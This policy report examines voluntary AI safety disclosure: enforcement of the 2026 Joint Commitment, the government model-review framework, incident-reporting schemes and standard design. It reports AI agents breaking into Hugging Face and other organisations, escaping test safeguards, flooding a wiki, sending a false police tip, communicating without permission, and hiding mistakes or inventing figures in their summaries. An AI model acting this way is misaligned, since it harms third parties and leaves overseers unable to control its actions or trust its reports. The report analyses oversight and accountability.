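The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is usually named as the body that can enforce voluntary commitments. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead now at a Washington think tank, explained the reasoning in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). If a company publicly commits to a practice and then fails to follow through, the FTC can treat the original statement as deceptive under existing law.

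It does need a statement specific enough to be false. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the Joint Commitment unfavourably with the US government's agreements with foreign investors, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The companies say what they "will" do in only one passage, where they promise to meet regularly and establish standards. Martin also finds the text less detailed than the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues had already criticised as too vague to score without extra criteria.

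The deadlines the companies accepted in December helped with some parts of the agreement more than others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to fixed dates for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards, but only "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. A false announcement about hiring an auditor would give the FTC a simple case. If the auditor started on time but did a superficial job, the agency would first have to decide what the company had promised. The Cato Institute, which likes the agreement's flexibility, asks who would determine whether internal controls are "robust" and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action.

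The FTC has become more active since Trump left it off his list of relevant agencies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Such an investigation could bring out much more than the Joint Commitment calls for, but the disclosure would be compelled, and most of it would go to the agency.

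Under deception law, the FTC can punish a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, so the risk falls on companies that sign. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their reasons are not public. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so a general dislike of such promises is unlikely to explain why they did not sign this one. A company that expects regulators to read its promises closely will either sign fewer of them or insist on softer wording. As a possible remedy, the Cato Institute mentions that courts might come to treat the agreement as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take years of litigation.

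Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, rejected the whole approach, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). As a claim about disclosure, this is too sweeping, because the Seoul commitments did get several large companies to publish something. The deadline for a substantial public document made the difference there, and the Joint Commitment has no such deadline. The closest equivalent is the roadmap due at the end of December, which will describe controls the companies plan to have.

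Mehta also observed that the Joint Commitment builds on measures that companies had already taken voluntarily. A signatory that already had an internal safety team and outside evaluators can meet much of the agreement by renaming existing arrangements. This is easier to detect now than it was in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft provide a comparison, though a very small one. Anyone who records, before the end of December, what all eight companies disclose about their auditors and board committees will also have the baseline that Wang and colleagues lacked.

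### Is the June 2026 framework voluntary?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the US government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can review them for cybersecurity and national security risks. Whether developers can really decline has been in dispute almost ever since.

The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary. Early readers accepted this. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as even lighter-touch than a previous draft and as a sign that the administration felt it had to do something, however timid.

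Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw both from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved roughly 20 partners and quotes an unnamed AI executive who called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". The administration agreed to a broad release of the model in July.

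The Center for American Progress concludes from these events, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but others with less reason to object have reached similar conclusions. HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" in *License to model* (2026).

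The argument depends on why the government acted against Anthropic. If the export controls punished the company for refusing a request, the framework had a legal penalty behind it and was not voluntary. That is hard to establish because the administration did not finish the framework until August, and in June Anthropic had no completed scheme to join. The Next Web reports that the controls followed a security warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

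A developer planning its next release knows that the government can take a model off the market at short notice, and that officials may be less likely to do so if they have already examined the model. Submitting it is therefore prudent even if no official makes a threat. The framework is still legally voluntary, but a company's participation is poor evidence that it wanted to disclose anything.

This kind of pressure probably increases disclosure to the government. OpenAI said it showed officials its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch. Some of that would have happened without the order, since OpenAI described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government, and several developers had already agreed to let federal evaluators review their models. The limited release was a larger change from normal practice than the preview, but it restricted who could use the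 model and gave no one more information about it.

The public cannot measure the increase, because the administration has kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had not released the version they finalised the month before. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear by mid-October which models the framework covered, or whether a participating developer could share the same model with a foreign government. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration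 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials may have good reasons to withhold what they learn about a model's ability to break into computer systems. The questions they ask and the definition of a covered model seem less likely to help an attacker. Publishing both would let outsiders work out which developers should be taking part and what the government ought to know about their models, without revealing any company's answers.

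## Reporting incidents: the hardest information to volunteer

A company can choose when to write a safety framework and what it says, but it has an incident to report only when something has gone wrong, and often nobody outside the company knows about it. Disclosure theory predicts that companies will disclose least in that situation, because outsiders can't tell a company that is hiding an incident from one that has had none. AI developers still disclosed a long series of incidents in 2026, though most of the important disclosures came after another company or outside researchers had revealed something.

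### What a count of incidents can hide

The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on how many happen, how many of those it notices, and how many of those it decides to report. Suppose a developer's agents misbehave 200 times in a year. It notices 10% of the incidents and publishes half of those, so the public hears of 10. The next year there are only 100 incidents, but better monitoring catches half of them and the developer publishes 60% of those. The public now hears of 30 incidents, three times as many as the year before, even though half as many happened.

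Comparing companies is just as risky. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents that METR found in developers' public documents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them, and one OpenAI blog post supplied three. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often, because METR included only incidents that a document described in enough detail. A company that published nothing would have had no incidents in this count. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or never caught.

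A fall in reported incidents may also mean that incidents have become harder to see. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI reports fewer incidents with Astra, that may be one reason.

### How aviation persuades pilots to report

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report such close calls, but many were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots,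 took over collecting the reports.

The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name and contact details, so an analyst can call with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA's rules bar it from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

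Filing also benefits the pilot more directly. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the pilot filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved an accident or a crime, and the pilot must have had a clean record for five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

Pilots therefore gain most by reporting mistakes that somebody else may have seen. A pilot has good reason to file within the ten days after straying from an assigned altitude on a controller's radar, and less reason after making an error alone in the cockpit.

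The reports cannot show how often incidents happen. If NASA receives accounts of 500 separate wrong turns in a year, pilots made at least 500, but the true figure could be 600 or 60,000. A rise in reports might mean that pilots made more wrong turns, or just that the form became more convenient. The reports also cannot prove that the system made flying safer, because aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades.

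The system protects individuals, whereas AI schemes mostly ask companies to report on themselves. People who want to report a flaw in someone else's AI system get less help. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers who look for flaws did not know the channels existed.

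### What hospital staff leave out

American hospitals also ask staff to report harm to patients, and researchers can check those reports against medical records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published such a check in 2012. Doctors had looked for harm caused by care in the records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals which of the cases the doctors found were in their incident reporting systems, and estimated that staff had reported 14% of them.

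According to hospital administrators, staff did not report about three-fifths of all the events because they had not thought of them as something to report. Another quarter were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may prefer these explanations to admitting that staff feared blame. But the explanations suggest that protection from punishment would not be enough, because people have to recognise an incident before they can report it.

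Classen and colleagues found an even lower share in 2011 at three American hospitals that had already worked on safety. They examined 795 patients' records with three methods, which together found 393 harmful events, and the hospitals' voluntary reports contained four of them. Both studies treat the reviewers' judgement as correct. Doctors can disagree about whether care caused a particular harm, but even a good deal of disagreement would leave most of the gap between the events found and the events reported.

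Transcripts of what models did during tests are AI developers' equivalent of medical records. A developer can search them for incidents that its staff never reported, as Anthropic did in 2026. Outside researchers generally cannot, so nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 14% figure for the AI industry.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

Outsiders would probably have learned of some of the year's incidents without the developer's help.

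| Incident | Who told the public first | Would outsiders have found out anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July | The break-in, yes; OpenAI's part in it, perhaps |
| Anthropic's models gain access to three organisations | Anthropic, in late July | Only if one of them had noticed and traced it |
| OpenAI's agents fill a disused wiki with posts | Outside researchers, on 4 September | They did |
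| Six earlier cases at OpenAI | OpenAI, on 16 September | Very unlikely in most cases |
| OpenAI's agents use two federal bodies' websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI, in late September | The agencies might have seen the traffic without knowing its source |
| Anthropic's models send a false police tip and file visa applications | Anthropic and the bodies affected, around 9 October | Unlikely |

Hugging Face announced the break-in without naming a culprit, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that its staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI's statement identified the culprit, and its technical report on 26 August provided much of the explanation.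 Hugging Face or the police might eventually have traced the attack, but the victim of an anonymous break-in has no obvious reason to suspect a safety test.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. Few of the year's other disclosures came with an outside check.

OpenAI also admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Hospitals lose many reports in the same way, when someone sees a warning sign but the people who could act on it do not recognise it as an incident.

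Anthropic then searched its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, published a letter asking whether Anthropic had learned of the incidents only by checking after OpenAI's disclosure. A follow-up letter complained that Anthropic had not answered another question, about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the tests before 23 July.

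The clearest case of a developer not disclosing an incident came to light in September. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

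### OpenAI's promise to report regularly

OpenAI published its reporting rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to AFP, the company will report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems. An incident can qualify at any stage from development to public use, even if it harmed nobody.

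Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident. Safety staff then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no timetable for complex ones. The most serious incidents are the most likely to be complex, so the deadlines apply mainly to less serious ones.

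The six cases released that day were new to the public. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes models that hid mistakes in their summaries, invented figures, and shared files in places their instructions did not allow. None had significant consequences. Outsiders might have found a file that an agent had left on a public website, but they would probably not have known what it was or who had put it there. The altered summaries left no trace outside OpenAI.

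Some of the six may not count as added disclosure, because OpenAI might have published them a few months later anyway. It admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often saved incidents for a joint report or a new model's system card. Still, publishing them earlier matters when other developers may be running similar tests.

The framework also lets OpenAI choose which incidents to report. The company warned that its reports describe individual cases and do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. In one case, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing its summaries, but readers cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many summaries the company checked. A company could follow the procedure and still choose to publish its less embarrassing failures, much as utilities once chose which projects to report to the American greenhouse gas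 registry.

Later in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It found this through a wider review of its models' activity, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Outsiders were still finding incidents too. Transluce, a research laboratory, detected that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to attack the Department of Education's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

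### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic published its own batch of minor incidents on 9 October. Besides the police tip and the visa applications, these included models running commands through basic software flaws and getting around restrictions on public data. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes passages saying that Anthropic had begun reviewing test transcripts in July, looking first for break-ins as serious as those it had already reported and then for milder cases. Like the doctors' search of hospital records, the review found incidents that ordinary reporting had missed.

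Outsiders would probably never have connected either incident to Anthropic. The police website's spam filter caught the false tip before homicide detectives saw it, and the form contained no name. The State Department had the visa applications but did not process them because they were incomplete. Citing a department official, the conservative site PJ Media reports that 19 of the 20 applications dated from August 2025. If so, most went unexplained for more than a year.

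Anthropic did not name the bodies affected, partly because some had asked it not to. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip and then nine days to tell the police, so better monitoring could have shortened the delay much more than a prompt-reporting rule, which would have cut about a week.

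Each disclosure in this sequence made the next more likely. Anthropic looked for break-ins after OpenAI admitted to one, and OpenAI wrote its framework after the wiki researchers embarrassed it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. Companies may have found it easier to admit incidents once others had, or they may have feared that somebody else would expose them. In either case, an evaluator could not credit the autumn's reports to OpenAI's framework or any other single scheme.

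### What candour cost OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. The suit asks a court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misled the public about it.

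Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the case began with an incident OpenAI itself disclosed. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a prosecutor show what a company knew and when.

Keeping quiet would not necessarily have served OpenAI better, since it would have looked far worse in court if its silence had come out later. Bonta also complained that OpenAI had not provided detailed information about dozens of other incidents, and called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Judging developers by their number of known incidents is indeed unfair, because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have fewer.

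Aviation-style protection would not have prevented this lawsuit, because the FAA's promise excludes accidents. It could have covered most of the six cases in OpenAI's September release, which harmed nobody and which regulators would not otherwise have known about.

### SAFE: confidentiality without immunity

SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange for confidential incident reports, is the AI proposal closest to the aviation system, which the Linux Foundation cites as an example. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft. The exchange would analyse the whole system involved in an incident, including the model, human operators and suppliers. It could then publish tests and detection rules for other companies to use. The announcement includes a request for "timely notification" of affected organisations but no deadline in days.

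Nvidia founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which sponsors SAFE, but has since stepped back so that the Linux Foundation can host the alliance as a neutral party, according to Techzine. Neutrality matters because many potential participants compete with Nvidia or depend on its chips. The draft also recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings.

Amazon and Microsoft belong to the alliance, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most incidents on record in 2026, had not joined when the alliance proposed SAFE in August. SAFE would still have some use without them, because victims could also report incidents. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported the July break-in before anyone knew where it came from.

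SAFE was not yet a working exchange in September, so companies could not file reports with it. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a draft open for comment, and Techzine described what it was expected to do.

The draft offers confidentiality and an independent body to receive reports, but not the FAA's promise to limit punishment. An industry group has no power to make such a promise. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations, so a company that reported an incident would remain liable for it. A private promise of confidentiality would probably not stop a court from ordering the company, or even the exchange, to hand over the report.

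A legislature can provide the missing protection. A 2005 American law makes much of what hospitals report to patient safety organisations confidential and generally keeps it out of lawsuits, but patients' lawyers can still obtain the ordinary medical record. A similar law for AI could protect a company's analysis of an incident without protecting the underlying logs.

### When the law requires a report

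California's SB 53 mainly makes large developers publish safety documents, but it also requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). The public cannot request the reports under the state's records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and has to rely on an annual summary.

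California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's threshold, and the law's definition of an incident helps explain why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means events on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

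The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. This is closer to what happened in July, but the category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack.

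Governor Gavin Newsom has asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI also wants the law changed, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a duty would uncover incidents that companies now miss and therefore can't report. It would also bind rivals that have disclosed less than OpenAI.

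OpenAI did notify the European authorities about Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web adds that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't fit cleanly into any of these categories.

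The American federal guidance of October 2026 has a much broader definition. Hoefer says a "control incident" is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not it affects anyone else. An outsider's successful trick does not count as the primary cause. Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence and find the root cause before restarting a system. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to the government.

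| Arrangement | What it covers | Who receives the report | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A few kinds of incident, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | The state's emergency services office | Yes |
| EU rules | Serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm | The AI Office and national authorities | Yes |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses, with or without harm | Three federal agencies | No |
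| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment, with or without harm | The public | No |
| SAFE (draft) | Security incidents and near misses | The exchange, in confidence | No |

The compulsory rules cover the fewest incidents, and OpenAI's framework is the only one under which reports go straight to the public. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but most of the incidents of 2026 were too minor to meet that test.

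### Should reporting become compulsory?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. It points out that even the EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of the lessons.

GovAI proposes compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and share lessons, and governments would check that developers made the repairs. Most of the incidents of 2026 happened before release or during internal tests, so extending the rules to those stages would probably make the largest difference.

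GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. The wiki researchers and Transluce had to work out the source from traces the agents left behind. If a website's owner could tell whose agent had filled in a form, the developer would gain much less by staying silent, so better tracing could increase voluntary disclosure even without a new duty to report.

GovAI's other proposal is a trial of safe harbours, which would limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly. It is hard to decide what the protection should cover. If it covers serious harm, a company could escape responsibility by filing a report. If it covers only harmless events, it won't encourage companies to report the incidents they most fear disclosing. The FAA accepts the second problem, and separate rules require airlines to report accidents.

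One argument for voluntary incident reporting is that nobody yet knows which incidents matter most. This is a better argument than the claim by President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks that AI needs no new safety laws. OpenAI calls its framework a first step towards standards and says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. A law passed too early could lock in a poor definition of an incident, as SB 53 arguably did, and companies might then disclose only the legal minimum. Pilots' voluntary reports to NASA are useful partly because pilots write them to explain a mistake, not to satisfy a regulator.

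These are good reasons to keep a voluntary channel for near misses, but weaker reasons to rely on one for break-ins at other companies. OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI, which can withdraw it. Fortune reported that some researchers doubted from the start that a voluntary framework would be enough. A developer that dislikes the attention OpenAI and Anthropic received can avoid it by not searching its transcripts. That option would disappear only if developers were required to search and someone outside the company checked the search.

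## Designing a reporting standard that brings out new information

The designers of a reporting scheme have to decide what to ask, which answers to require, who will read them, and what happens to a firm that stops replying. Evidence on these choices is mostly indirect. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that AI standards often lack a formal way to measure their adoption or effects, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

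### Asking for a method, a number and a date

The wording of the questions caused some of the vagueness in the first Hiroshima reports. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" When asked about privacy, for example, companies tended to reply that they had a policy and said little about how they hide personal details in training data.

The question about using incident reports to identify risks, which drew a bare "yes" from three developers, is a good one to rewrite. A more demanding version might read:

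> How many reports of incidents involving your AI systems did you log in 2026, and who could submit one? How do you decide whether a report reveals a new risk? How many reports led you to add a risk to your list or change a safeguard, and when did you last do so? If you keep no log, write "no log".

| Evasion | Answer to the original question | What the new version requires |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a policy that nobody applies | "Yes" | A count, and the date of the last change |
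| The company only plans to do it | "Yes, we are committed to learning from incidents" | A date, which it does not have |
| The company describes only its best case | One success story | The total, including reports that changed nothing |
| The company links to its website | A general page about safety | A page with this year's figures |
| The company has no process | A blank, or some general remarks | "No log", which counts as a full answer |

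A company can still avoid reporting incidents by defining them so narrowly that it logs almost none, so the form needs to define "incident" itself. A company can also log few incidents because it hardly looks for them. Asking what share of its agents' activity it searched would help readers judge whether a low count means that few incidents occurred or that the company hardly looked.

Precise answers take more work, and a dated admission is easier to use in court than a paragraph about learning, so some firms that would have filed a "yes" will stay out. Open questions can also put firms off. Bogen and colleagues heard that companies spent time deciding what to include, and the reports support this, since 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about models.

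Two cases already discussed suggest that narrow questions bring out more information: Preferred Networks' admission that it had no reward programme, and the answers that the Transparency Index obtained about protecting model weights. But neither case compares two wordings of the same question. The OECD could make that comparison with little effort by sending each wording to a random half of its participants. With 35 reports in 2026, each half would have 17 or 18 organisations, which is enough to detect a large difference in how detailed the answers are, but not a small one.

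### A worked case: tests for chemical and biological dangers

Precise questions matter even more for technical tests, where a small change in method can alter the result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as an earlier model, o1. In that test, the models only had to pick one answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. o3 had probably improved at a skill that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the easier format didn't show it.

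McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, then proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting such tests. Under the checklist, a developer should state, for instance, how many questions the test contains, which version of the model took it, how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

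Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) all helped write the checklist, and in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* they applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test, but only eight of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most five of 19.

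Google compared its model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. On one test, the humans had faced the harder format, which favors the model in the comparison. Google's readers could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

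Between them, the three companies met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part. This is useful to an organiser, because a developer will find it hard to argue that a detail is too dangerous or difficult to publish if a competitor has published it. None of the three met the other seven. Anthropic, for example, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving a sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan.

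All three companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades are a baseline and can't show whether the checklist works. Someone could now apply the same criteria to the companies' latest system cards. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the rest of the industry would probably have scored lower.

STREAM is unlikely to get new firms to report, because a developer that does not test for these dangers has nothing to enter. It should lead developers that do test to disclose more. Completing the checklist takes only modest staff time, since it comes with a three-page template. A greater worry is that some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

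### Breadth against depth

Nearly all developers will comply with a reporting standard that is easy enough to meet. In January 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, whose weights anyone can copy, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two had a model card, and 376 cards included something specific about safety. But the standard template makes the section on risks optional, and developers often wrote little more than a warning that the model might produce harmful content. Popular models had no fuller documentation on safety and permitted uses than obscure ones, which suggests that users were not demanding it.

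To illustrate the trade-off between asking more questions and attracting more firms, suppose 50 firms could join a scheme, each extra question deters one firm, and each participant reveals one new fact for every five questions it answers.

| Form | Firms that join | New facts per firm | Total new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 25 questions | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 40 questions | 10 | 8 | 80 |
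| 10 required questions and 30 optional ones | 40 | 2 to 8 | Up to 185 |

The shortest form attracts four times as many firms as the longest but brings out no more information. The total information from a form with q questions is (50 − q) × q ÷ 5, which is largest at 25 questions.

A required core with optional parts can do better than any single form. All 40 firms answer the ten core questions. Ten of them would have accepted the longest form, so they answer everything. Another 15 stop after 25 questions, and the remaining 15 answer only the core. The total is 10 × 8 + 15 × 5 + 15 × 2 = 185.

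That is the best case, because firms may skip optional questions that they would have answered if joining required it. The core produces 80 facts and the optional parts up to 105. To beat the 125 facts from the 25-question form, the optional parts must produce more than 45, or about 43% of their maximum. Large developers that answered compulsory OECD questions with links may well fall short of that.

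In the example, all facts are equally valuable, so it doesn't show which ones belong in the core. The core is better used for a few narrow questions that firms would rather skip, such as whether the company ran a named test and when. Organisers may prefer to ask about policies and committees because nobody will object, but most firms would answer those questions anyway.

The core can also vary with the firm. Bogen and colleagues recommend matching questions to a company's size and role, and setting minimum expectations, such as explaining who makes decisions in high-risk situations and how independent the safety team is of the product team. They warn that asking for too much detail may deter small firms. A scheme could therefore require the section on weapons tests only from developers of the most capable models. Without that requirement, it might attract 40 participants but produce no information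 about the few models that worry governments most.

### A record of what changed

Readers who rely on a safety framework need to know when the developer has changed it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every publicly available version of the frameworks of the 12 developers that have published one, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions, and the paper traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

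In this study, a commitment is any statement that the company will or may follow a practice. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

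| Would the reader learn of the change? | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of that kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
| No | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to identify 64% of material changes under the strict reading, which counts both of the lower rows, and 30% under the lenient reading, which counts only the last row. Both figures cover 392 changes in eight revisions by six developers. They exclude xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of them.

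Google DeepMind, for instance, had illustrated one of its thresholds with a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", with no figure or dates, although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

Under the strict reading, companies left 70% of weakenings out of their changelogs, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They omitted weakenings at a higher rate in seven of the eight revisions. A standard test gives a probability of about 2% that a gap this large would arise by chance, but that figure is too low because changes within one document are not independent. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the staff who write a changelog may be most eager to describe what they have added.

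Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

The study relies heavily on AI coders. A Claude model helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked several hundred against the documents, including every one for which a repeat run gave a different result. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on what had changed but much less on whether the company had announced it, mostly because they coded vague changelog entries differently. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate is also sensitive to coding decisions, since a late round of checking moved 84 changes out of the "no" group. No other person coded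 the changes independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. A second human coder would add more reassurance than another model.

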